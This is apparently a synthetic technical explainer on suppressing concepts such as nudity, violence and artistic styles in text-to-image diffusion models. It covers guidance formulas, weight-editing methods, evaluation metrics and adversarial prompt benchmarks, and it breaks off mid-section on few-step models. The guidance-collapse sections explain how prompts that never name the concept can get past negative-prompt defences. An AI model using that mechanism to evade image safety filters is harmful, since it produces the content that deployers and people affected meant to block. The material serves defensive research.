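# Suppressing concepts while an image model generates: negative prompts, embedding edits and activation steering, and their costs in speed and tuning

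## How a text-to-image model follows a prompt, and where a concept can be suppressed

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, SDXL and FLUX are among the best known, and anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine what each network computes. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web. A trained model can therefore draw things that the people who deploy it may not want, such as nudity, gore, the style of a living painter or a copyrighted cartoon character.

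Concept suppression means keeping a chosen concept out of a model's output while leaving other output unchanged. The obvious method is to filter the training data and retrain the model, but this takes a lot of compute. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for the filtered training run behind Stable Diffusion 2.0. The resulting model still produced explicit images. Two other families of methods need less compute. Inference-time methods act during each generation and leave the stored weights unchanged. Weight editing changes the weights once, by further training or by a formula. Both alter the same generation process, so it helps to follow one ordinary generation first.

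### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Its working parts are a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one vector for each, which together form the text embedding. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so each vector also carries information about the other words. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-text marker, and the model still generated a puppy. Replacing a word's vector is therefore not enough to remove the concept.

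The picture itself begins as random numbers. They fill a latent, a compressed representation of the image; with compression by a factor of 8 in each direction, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The denoiser is a network that predicts the noise in a latent. During training it receives latents of real images with a known amount of noise mixed in,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

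where $x_0$ is the clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the mixture at timestep $t$. Training reduces the squared error between $\epsilon$ and the network's prediction of it. Generation runs the other way. The denoiser predicts the noise in a latent that is nothing but noise, the sampler (the rule for taking a step) removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically about 50 times for the older Stable Diffusion models. One prediction from pure noise would be a poor guess at the final image, which is why the sampler goes in small steps. The early steps settle the broad layout and the later ones settle identity and detail. At the end the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

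The words reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each of these layers computes a query for every patch of the latent, and a key and a value for every token:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\qquad K = W_K\,e_p,\qquad V = W_V\,e_p,\qquad \text{output} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Here $\varphi(x_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the latent, $e_p$ is the text embedding, $d$ is the length of a key, and the three matrices $W$ are weights. The product $QK^T$ gives a score for each pair of patch and token, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into positive shares that add up to one. If a patch has scaled scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "sofa", the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the patch receives a blend of the two tokens' values in those proportions. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are often edited because they act only on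 the text.

Self-attention layers, which relate patches of the image to one another, can also contribute to a concept. When Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, the cross-attention layers contributed to the car only if the prompt contained the word, while the self-attention layers contributed either way. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TEA* that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process text and image in joint attention layers. A method built around separate cross-attention matrices therefore needs adapting before it works on these models.

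### Classifier-free guidance

In practice the sampler rarely uses the denoiser's prediction as it stands. It uses classifier-free guidance, a technique of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, which extrapolates from the prediction without the prompt towards the prediction with it:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e_\varnothing)\bigr].$$

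Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser with weights $\theta$, $x_t$ is the current latent, $t$ is the timestep, and $e_p$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the embeddings of the prompt and of an empty prompt. The user picks the guidance scale $s$. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s=1$ the formula returns the plain prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it moves past that prediction, further from the one for the empty prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the conditional prediction minus $w$ times the unconditional one, so their $w$ is $s-1$.) A larger scale gives images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

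In a simplified example of one step, the latent has only two numbers, (1.00, −0.40). The model predicts noise of (0.20, 0.50) without the prompt and (0.30, 0.46) with it. The difference is (0.10, −0.04). Multiplying it by $s=7.5$ gives (0.75, −0.30), and adding that to the first prediction gives (0.95, 0.20), well outside the range between the two predictions. If the sampler removes a tenth of this predicted noise, and we ignore the rescaling that real samplers also perform, the latent becomes (0.905, −0.42). Without the prompt it would have become (0.98, −0.45). The next step starts from the new latent, so these small differences accumulate over the run.

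The formula needs two outputs of the denoiser for the same latent, one under each text condition. The same network can produce both because training randomly replaces the prompt with an empty one, in 10 to 50 per cent of cases in Ho and Salimans's experiments. It still has to run twice at every step, because neither output can be derived from the other and the sampler can't reuse the unconditional prediction once the latent has changed. Fifty steps therefore take a hundred evaluations. Running the two side by side on the graphics card shortens the wait but raises the peak memory, so the twofold overhead remains in either time or memory, as *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022) points out.

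Distillation removes much of this work. A distilled model is a student network trained to reproduce, in very few steps, what a slower teacher produces in many. The standard example is SDXL-Turbo, whose training method was introduced in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023). The student starts from the weights of an existing diffusion model and trains on two losses. The adversarial loss is lower when a second network, the discriminator, classifies the student's images as real. The distillation loss is computed by adding fresh noise to the student's image, denoising it with the frozen teacher, and measuring the difference between the two results. The trained student needs 1 to 4 steps and uses no classifier-free guidance, so a one-step image takes a single evaluation of the denoiser. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion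 Distillation* (2024) reports that SD3-Turbo uses four steps where its teacher uses 50.

A distilled model does not compute the guidance difference that a negative prompt would modify, so any method that relies on this difference has to restore evaluations that distillation removed. Distilled models also take fewer steps to generate an image, so a fixed amount of extra work per image adds proportionally more to the run.

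### Three points of intervention

Some inference-time methods act on the guidance signal or the latent. A negative prompt, which names what the image should not contain, replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) instead computes a third prediction for a list of unwanted concepts and steers away from it. Other methods shift the latent directly between steps. All of these methods act at many or all of the steps, and each additional prediction requires another run of the denoiser.

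A method can also suppress a concept earlier, by altering the text embedding after the encoder produces it and before the denoiser receives it. For instance, it can project out the directions that correspond to nudity. The embedding normally stays the same throughout a run, so one change per image can be enough.

The last place to suppress a concept is in the activations, the intermediate outputs of a network's layers. One approach adds or subtracts a steering vector, usually the mean difference between activations from runs with the concept and runs without it. Another passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to represent them with a few active features, and turns down the features that represent the concept. Neither approach needs another full pass through the denoiser, but when applied inside the denoiser, both add computation at every step.

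Wherever a method intervenes, the user has to choose a steering strength, the number that sets how far it moves the guidance, embedding or activation. Some methods add a gate, a rule that applies the intervention only when the concept seems to be present.

Anyone who holds the code and the weights can remove any inference-time intervention, so its protection depends on how the model is deployed. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an online service, where an adversary can only send prompts and look at the images, from a public release of the weights. Users of an online service cannot switch the intervention off, and the operator can quickly change the list of suppressed concepts. After a public release, the intervention offers very little protection, which is the main reason to edit the weights instead.

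### Changing the weights once

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. The best-known method of this kind is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota and colleagues, which needs the name of the concept and no images. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains a second copy, with weights $\theta$, on a loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full. Let $\epsilon^*_c$ be the frozen copy's prediction for the concept $c$, and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ its prediction for an empty prompt. The loss is then

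$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - g\bigr\|^2,\qquad g = (1+\eta)\,\epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,\epsilon^*_c .$$

The target $g$ uses classifier-free guidance with its sign reversed, which moves the prediction away from the concept $c$ by an amount that $\eta$ sets. If the prompt in the two-number example above were for the concept itself, the original model would predict (0.30, 0.46) and the training target at $\eta=1$ would be (0.10, 0.54). Ordinary guidance later magnifies this shift. With the unconditional prediction unchanged and $s=7.5$, the guided result is (−0.55, 0.80), which is far from the unconditional prediction in the direction opposite the concept. Training takes 1,000 updates of one example each. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that a prompt names, such as an artist. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits concepts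 like nudity, which can appear in images even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Closed-form editing replaces that training loop with a formula. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, rewrites only $W_K$ and $W_V$. The editor supplies a set $E$ of concepts to erase, a destination for each (the word "art" for a painter's name, an empty prompt for nudity) and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. In the version that Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) use in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the new matrix $W$ minimises the weighted sum $A+\lambda_1B+\lambda_2C$, where

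$$A=\sum_{E}\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2,\qquad B=\sum_{P}\|(W-W^{\text{old}})\,c_j\|^2,\qquad C=\|W-W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

The term $A$ sends each erased embedding $c_i$ to the output that its destination $c_i^*$ used to have, and $B$ holds the preserved embeddings $c_j$ in place. The term $C$ keeps the whole matrix near its old values and, as *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains, guarantees that the solution exists, because solving the problem requires inverting a matrix. This is a least-squares problem, so the exact minimum comes from one line of linear algebra:

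$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_i^*c_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P} c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2 I\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^T+\lambda_1\sum_{P} c_jc_j^T+\lambda_2 I\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

If a single erased embedding has length one and is at right angles to every preserved one, then with $\lambda_2=0.1$ its new output is about 0.91 times the destination's old output plus 0.09 times its own old output. The preserved embeddings' outputs do not change. Real concepts overlap, and the more a neighbouring concept overlaps with the erased one, the more the preservation terms must counteract the edit's effect on it.

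UCE redirects the embeddings on the editor's list, and other embeddings may still lead to the old picture. Gong and colleagues look for them deliberately. Their method, RECE, begins with a UCE edit and then solves for a new embedding $c'$ whose keys and values in the edited model come as close as possible to those of the erased concept in the original model:

$$c'=\arg\min_{v}\Bigl(\lambda\|v\|^2+\sum_{m}\|W_m^{\text{new}}v-W_m^{\text{old}}c\|^2\Bigr).$$

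Here $m$ runs over the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. This problem also has a closed-form solution. RECE erases $c'$ with the UCE formula and repeats the cycle, three times for unsafe content and once for artistic styles. The term $\lambda\|v\|^2$ keeps $c'$ small to limit damage to unrelated concepts. Erasing an embedding of zero would change nothing, and erasing a small one disturbs those concepts less than erasing a large one.

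MACE, the method of Lu and colleagues, combines the two approaches to remove up to 100 concepts. It starts with a closed-form edit aimed at the words around the target phrase rather than the phrase itself, since those words carry traces of it. In a prompt about an airplane, the other words get the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had said "sky". MACE then trains a small adapter for each concept, called a LoRA, which is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For this training, the original model generates eight images of the concept, a segmentation tool marks where the concept appears, and the loss penalizes attention from those regions to the target words. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when a face becomes identifiable, and largely avoids the early steps, which form only a generic outline. This keeps the removal of one celebrity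 named Paul from affecting others with that name. Finally, another least-squares formula merges all the adapters into a single set of weights. MACE needs a separate training run for each concept. It also depends on diffusion timesteps, which, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), rules it out for image models that generate token by token.

### Measuring removal and preservation

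Most measurements of concept removal come from automatic detectors. NudeNet labels body parts, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and researchers choose which labels to count and above what threshold. These choices vary between papers and even within one. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, use a threshold of 0.45 for most tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX, with two versions of NudeNet and different lists of labels, to match earlier work. Gong and colleagues use 0.6 and add up detections of eight body parts, including feet and armpits. Their total counts detections rather than explicit images, so it can't be compared with a percentage from another paper. For violence and other disturbing content, the usual detector is Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images. Jain and colleagues call their violence figures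 only indicative, because violence has no sharp definition and the detector is noisy.

Test results depend on the prompts as much as on the detector. The Inappropriate Image Prompts set (I2P), from Schramowski and colleagues, holds 4,703 prompts written by real users, many of which look harmless but still produce offensive images. It tests how well a method prevents accidental output. Adversarial prompts are written or computed to draw out a suppressed concept, often without naming it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these prompts whose images still show the concept, according to the detector. Four adversarial sets are often used for nudity: Ring-A-Bell (95 prompts in each of three versions), MMA-Diffusion (1,000), P4D (151) and UnLearnDiffAtk (142). The P4D prompts came from attacks on ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion. An attacker who optimises prompts against a newer method may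 well succeed more often than these fixed prompts do.

Preservation needs measures of its own, and the commonest is FID. It passes two sets of images through a standard recognition network, summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, and computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

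A lower FID means the generated images are more similar to a reference set, and the choice of reference changes what FID measures. It measures realism and variety when the reference is real photographs, usually from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. When the reference is the unedited model's images, it measures how far the method has moved the output. If a method changed every picture but kept them all realistic, only the second measure would detect the change. Gong and colleagues measure against the unedited model and leave that model's own entry blank. Jain and colleagues report an FID well above zero for the unedited model, so they use a different reference. FIDs computed against different references are not comparable, and FID also varies with the number of images.

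The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its caption by computing the similarity between the vectors that the CLIP network assigns to them. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.30 becomes 30. Researchers normally compute both FID and CLIP score on COCO captions, which describe everyday things such as kitchens, dogs and buses, so a method that removes Van Gogh's style could do well on both even if it also ruins Rembrandt's.

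Experimenters detect this kind of damage by measuring accuracy on retained concepts, which the model should still draw correctly. They suppress one of ten object classes, generate images of the other nine and count how often an image classifier recognises them. For artistic styles, Jain and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o as the judge and report how often it recognises both the erased style and the unrelated styles.

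Removal and preservation need to be measured together, because a model that answered every prompt with grey noise would have an ASR of zero, and an untouched model would preserve everything. Farashah and colleagues express the conflict between the two goals in terms of concept risk, the probability that a modified model draws the concept on prompts from a given distribution. Erasure requires a low risk on prompts that used to produce the concept, and preservation requires unchanged behaviour on unrelated prompts. Strong changes also affect the unrelated prompts, while cautious ones leave the model vulnerable to attack. Lu and colleagues add that removal should extend to synonyms and that the replacement image should look natural, a condition that a nudity detector does not check. When one method has a lower ASR than another but a worse FID or lower retained accuracy, these results don't establish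 which is better, because the second method might match or beat the first at a higher steering strength.

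## What the equations predict for negative prompts and latent steering

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. If $\epsilon_p$, $\epsilon_{np}$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ are the predictions for the prompt, the negative prompt and the empty prompt at the current latent, the guided prediction becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{np} + s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np}).$$

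A negative prompt adds no computation when guidance is already on, because the denoiser still runs only twice per step. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, treat negative prompting as the simplest baseline for removing a concept. They also show that an artificial token, trained on human ratings of generated images, can replace the concept's name.

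To see what the rule does to the concept, measure both predictions from the unconditional one. Let $d_p=\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing$ be the prompt's direction and $d_n=\epsilon_{np}-\epsilon_\varnothing$ the concept's. Then

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,d_p-(s-1)\,d_n .$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the sampler adds 7.5 times the prompt's direction and subtracts 6.5 times the concept's. In the two-number example from the previous section, the model predicted (0.20, 0.50) without the prompt and (0.30, 0.46) with it, and ordinary guidance gave (0.95, 0.20). If the model predicts (0.26, 0.52) with the negative prompt, negative prompting gives (0.56, 0.07).

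The multiplier of 6.5 is the same whether the picture is turning into the unwanted concept or into a bus. Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, set out what it ought to be. Up to a negative factor, a noise prediction is the gradient of the latent's log-probability. For a model that should draw anything except the concept $c$, that gradient is

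$$\nabla\log p(x\mid\neg c)=\nabla\log p(x)-\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)}\bigl[\nabla\log p(x\mid c)-\nabla\log p(x)\bigr].$$

The bracket corresponds to the concept's direction, and the fraction in front of it is the odds that the current latent belongs to the concept. If that probability is 1 per cent, the multiplier should be about 0.01. At 50 per cent it should be 1, and at 99 per cent it should be 99. Ignoring the prompt's effect, a constant multiplier of 6.5 is right only when the probability is about 87 per cent. It is far too strong for most harmless pictures and too weak when the latent almost certainly belongs to the concept.

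These odds are unknown during a run, so methods approximate them. Dynamic Negative Guidance, by Koulischer and colleagues, updates an estimate at each step by checking whether the conditional or the unconditional prediction better explains how the latent moved. According to Takagi and Sugiyama, the error of this estimate has no known bound, and the steering strength in such methods has no defined meaning for the distribution of generated images. Their method starts from an explicit target, $p(x)\,(1-p(c\mid x))^{\lambda}$. It generates many samples together, trains a small classifier on them during the run, and resamples them to fit the target. The result becomes exact as the number of samples grows, so the method is more useful as a reference point than as a low-compute filter for single images.

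The timing of the push also matters. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Ban and colleagues, which found that a negative prompt takes effect with a delay, neutralising content that the model has already begun to draw. Applying it in the earliest steps can even induce the unwanted object, so Ban and colleagues recommend switching it on later.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues adapt the push to the picture. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), keeps the empty prompt alongside its third prediction, $\epsilon_S$, whose default text names 20 kinds of unwanted content, from hate and nudity to theft and cruelty. The guided prediction is

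$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing-\gamma),\qquad \gamma=\mu\odot(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing)+s_m\nu .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the safety term and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, so every number in the latent has its own factor:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\bigl(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon_p-\epsilon_S|\bigr) & \text{where } \epsilon_p-\epsilon_S<\tau,\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

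The equation printed in the paper has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the text describes a clip that limits the factor, which requires the minimum. An element receives the push only if the prompt's prediction exceeds the concept's by less than the threshold $\tau$. The safety scale $s_S$ sets how quickly the factor rises to its ceiling of 1.

In the same two-number example, $\epsilon_S$ is (0.26, 0.52), the threshold is 0.01 and the safety scale is 1,000. The prompt's prediction minus the concept's is (0.04, −0.06). The first element is above the threshold, so it keeps its ordinary guidance. The second is below it and its factor reaches 1, which changes the result from the ordinary (0.95, 0.20) to (0.95, 0.05).

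The sampler also leaves the safety term out for a few warm-up steps so that the overall composition can form. Momentum then strengthens any push that keeps the same direction from step to step. It uses $\nu$, a running average of past safety terms that is updated as $\nu\leftarrow\beta_m\nu+(1-\beta_m)\gamma$ and builds up even during the warm-up. If the same push $g$ recurs at every step, the safety term approaches $g/(1-s_m)$, which is $2g$ at a momentum scale $s_m$ of 0.5. Schramowski and colleagues warn that higher values of $s_m$ are likely to produce visible artifacts.

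They offer these settings as four presets. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of images generated from the I2P prompts that their classifiers flagged, and the FID on COCO captions. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, these were 39 per cent and 14.43.

| Preset | Warm-up steps | $s_S$ | $\tau$ | $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ | Flagged on I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | – | 29% | 15.81 |
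| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 9% | 18.76 |

The safety scale matters little at these values, because even at Medium the factor reaches its ceiling once an element's difference exceeds 0.001. The threshold has more influence, because it determines how much of the latent is pushed. From Medium to Strong, the threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.025, the warm-up shortens by three steps and the momentum grows. Max has no warm-up and sets the threshold so high that practically every element qualifies. Medium tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, while Strong and Max added progressively more clothing. The 9 per cent at Max may be close to the lowest measurable value, since Schramowski and colleagues put the classifiers' false-positive rate at about the same level.

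Using the same text as a plain negative prompt left 18 per cent of images flagged, about as many as Medium. Schramowski and colleagues also object to negative prompting because it offers no fine control, always changes the image a great deal, and takes away a tool that users want. Jain and colleagues report the opposite ranking for nudity. On the K16 version of Ring-A-Bell, which has the shortest adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 91.58 per cent for Medium, 61.05 for Strong and 42.11 for Max, against 34.74 for negative prompting. The wording of the concept may explain part of the reversal, because Jain and colleagues' negative prompt names only nudity and body parts, whereas the default SLD text covers 20 harms in one embedding. Warm-up may also contribute, because it gives an adversarial prompt several steps of full guidance before any defence begins.

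*SEGA* (2023), a related scheme from some of the same researchers, was designed for general image editing. It can push towards a concept as well as away from it, for instance turning a king into a queen by subtracting "male" and adding "female". It keeps warm-up and momentum but selects elements differently. It takes the concept's direction, $\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing$, keeps only the elements with the largest absolute values, and scales those by an edit strength. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the elements were enough to make the desired change. The selection doesn't depend on the prompt, so the push is present even when the prompt is unrelated to the concept. The guidance scale doesn't multiply this push, so if the prompt's direction coincides with the concept's, the edit strength has to match the guidance scale to cancel the concept in the selected elements. Each additional concept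 needs another prediction.

### When the prompt and the negative prompt predict the same noise

Negative prompting has a weakness that follows directly from its formula. Jain and colleagues define the gap between the two predictions as $\delta=\|\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np}\|_2$. Subtracting $\epsilon_{np}$ from both sides of the guidance rule and taking lengths gives

$$\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon_{np}\|_2=s\,\delta .$$

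The push away from the negative prompt is therefore the guidance scale times the gap. With $s=7.5$, a gap of 3 gives a push of 22.5 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.75. When the gap is zero, the guided prediction equals $\epsilon_{np}$, the model's prediction for what the user wanted to avoid. Counting copies of the concept's direction gives the same result, because the prompt adds 7.5 copies and the negative prompt subtracts 6.5, leaving one.

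Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse. A prompt can cause it without naming the concept, because only the model's predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt have to agree. A word filter would miss such a prompt. Raising the guidance scale doesn't help, because it multiplies the near-zero gap between the predictions and also amplifies any steering the prompt retains.

To check whether this happens in practice, they measured the gap at every step for harmless prompts and for the K16 adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts had smaller gaps throughout the run. Their gap fell below 1.0 with probability 0.39, compared with 0.10 for the harmless prompts. Most adversarial steps still had gaps above 1.0, so the collapse is usually partial. Because the two groups overlap, a rule based on the gap alone will sometimes act on harmless prompts.

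The proposed repair changes the starting point of the extrapolation:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np}).$$

The guidance term still shrinks to zero with the gap, but the prediction now falls back to the unconditional one. The only change from standard negative prompting is that the formula subtracts 7.5 copies of the concept's direction instead of 6.5. This is a modest increase for an ordinary prompt, but for a prompt that matches the concept, it removes the one copy that was left. The sampler must compute three predictions per step instead of two. Liu and colleagues had already used the same formula in 2022 to combine several prompts in one image, and Jain and colleagues' contribution is to use it as a defence.

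The unconditional prediction is a milder fallback than the concept, but it doesn't undo earlier steps because it still depends on the current latent. If that latent already contains a half-formed nude figure, the model will tend to finish it even with an empty prompt.

SLD also starts from the unconditional prediction. Without momentum, its formula reduces to this repaired rule wherever its factor $\mu$ equals 1. When the gap becomes very small, $\mu$ shrinks and SLD reverts to ordinary guidance towards the prompt, which is a worse fallback than either rule above. Most of the gaps that Jain and colleagues measured are too large for that. A total gap of 1.0, spread evenly over the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion latent, is about 0.008 per number, and SLD's Medium setting keeps $\mu$ at 1 down to 0.001. The shrinking factor therefore probably doesn't explain SLD's high attack success rates.

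### A gradient step on the latent

Even with the new starting point, an adversarial prompt can still steer the image through whatever remains of $\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np}$. Jain and colleagues' full method, TraSCE, therefore also moves the latent itself at each step:

$$x_t\leftarrow x_t-\lambda\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}_t,\qquad \mathcal{L}_t=-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ is lowest when the gap is zero, so the step moves the latent to where the two predictions agree more closely. This deliberately brings about the collapse, because collapse now leads to the unconditional prediction. The strength $\lambda$ sets the length of the step, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how small the gap must be before the step has much effect. The sampler computes all three predictions before it moves the latent and doesn't recompute them, so the move affects predictions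 only from the next sampling step on. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the denoiser, which makes this the compute-heavy part of the method.

Differentiating the loss shows when the step is large:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{L}_t=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)J^{T}(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np}),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np}$ with respect to the latent. The exponential is the gate. With $\sigma=1$, it is about 0.88 for a gap of 0.5, 0.61 for a gap of 1 and 0.01 for a gap of 3. A harmless prompt with a large gap therefore passes almost untouched.

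The gradient also contains the prediction difference, which has length $\delta$. If $J$ stays roughly the same, the step size is proportional to the gap times the gate, which is about 0.44, 0.61 and 0.03 for those three gaps. The step is largest when the gap equals $\sigma$ and zero when the gap is zero. Jain and colleagues use $\sigma=1$ for nudity and narrower gates for violence and artistic styles.

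They tested the two components separately on nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for long (K77), medium (K38) and short (K16) prompts, and the FID on 10,000 COCO captions.

| Extrapolation starts from | Gradient step | K77 | K38 | K16 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | no | 17.89 | 28.42 | 34.74 | 18.33 |
| Negative prompt | yes | 10.63 | 10.63 | 13.82 | 18.45 |
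| Empty prompt | no | 4.21 | 10.52 | 11.57 | 18.59 |
| Empty prompt | yes | 1.05 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 17.41 |

On K16, changing only the starting point cut the successes from 33 of the 95 prompts to 11, and the gradient step reduced them to 2. The drop from 33 to 11 strongly supports the collapse analysis, because the two rules differ by only one copy of the concept's direction.

The second row of the table is harder to explain. With the negative prompt as the starting point, the gradient step made attacks on K16 succeed less than half as often, even though closing the gap should bring the guided prediction closer to the concept and make them succeed more often. This may be because the step also changes the latent, and could move it to a region where neither the prompt nor the concept has much influence on the prediction. The ablation shows that the gradient step works, but the stated reason can't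 fully explain why.

Jain and colleagues tried other signals for moving the latent, each on top of standard negative prompting. Gradients from the nudity detector NudeNet left an attack success rate of 19.14 per cent on K16 and raised FID to 51.67. Gradients from CLIP left a rate of 24.46 per cent with an FID of 19.82. Their own step did better on both measures, with a rate of 13.82 per cent and an FID of 18.45. Without the gate, directly minimising the squared gap visibly damaged pictures of harmless subjects such as a parked motorcycle.

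Closeness can also be measured by angle. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine of the angle between the prompt's direction and the concept's, and keeps its intervention on from the first step at which the cosine passes a threshold. The angle and distance measures disagree when a prompt has little effect on the prediction. Suppose both directions have length 0.5 and are at right angles. The cosine is zero, so the cosine gate stays shut. But the distance between them is only 0.71, so TraSCE's gate with $\sigma=1$ would be at 0.78.

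Kil and colleagues also object to describing a broad harm with a single text, since one embedding has to cover everything from nudity to suggestive poses. They divide each harm into categories and use the attention layers to locate each category in the image. In that region only, they add a multiple of the safe alternative's direction minus the harmful direction, so a region that is turning into a naked body moves towards "clothed person". This difference doesn't contain the prompt's prediction, so it doesn't vanish when the prompt matches the concept. But the method needs keywords, example images and safe alternatives for every harm, and the denoiser has to process both the harmful and the safe text of each category.

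### Negative prompts in distilled models

Distilled models normally run without guidance. That amounts to a guidance scale of 1, where the formula for negative prompting becomes

$$\epsilon_{np}+1\cdot(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_{np})=\epsilon_p .$$

The negative prompt cancels out and has no effect at all.

Turning guidance back on doesn't solve the problem. Guo and Du forced a guidance scale of 2.8 on the distilled model SD3.5-Large-Turbo at four steps, with a Canadian winter landscape as the prompt and "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed and the colours became oversaturated. In *Normalized Attention Guidance*, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the large steps. In a run of 50 steps, each step changes little and the two predictions share a structure, so their difference isolates the concept. With one to four steps, each prediction is already a nearly finished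 picture, and the two pictures may have different compositions. Extrapolating from one to the other then produces artifacts because the gap between them is too large, whereas in guidance collapse it is too small.

The number of steps seems to matter more than the absence of guidance. FLUX.1-dev also lacks ordinary classifier-free guidance but takes a few dozen steps, and when Jain and colleagues applied TraSCE to it, the attack success rate on K16 fell from 83.16 to 9.47 per cent.

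For few-step models, several methods move the subtraction into the attention layers. Let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the outputs of one attention layer for the prompt and the negative prompt. NASA, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses $Z^+-\phi Z^-$. It worked at low strength on the distilled model NitroSD-Realism, but Chen and colleagues found it broke the images of FLUX-Schnell even at low strength. They attribute this to activations drifting outside the range the later layers can handle.

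Their alternative, normalized attention guidance (NAG), limits the drift in three operations. It extrapolates, shrinks the result if it has grown too much, and blends it with the original:

$$\tilde Z=Z^++\phi\,(Z^+-Z^-),\qquad \hat Z=\frac{\min(R,R_{\max})}{R}\,\tilde Z,\qquad Z^{\text{NAG}}=\alpha\hat Z+(1-\alpha)Z^+ .$$

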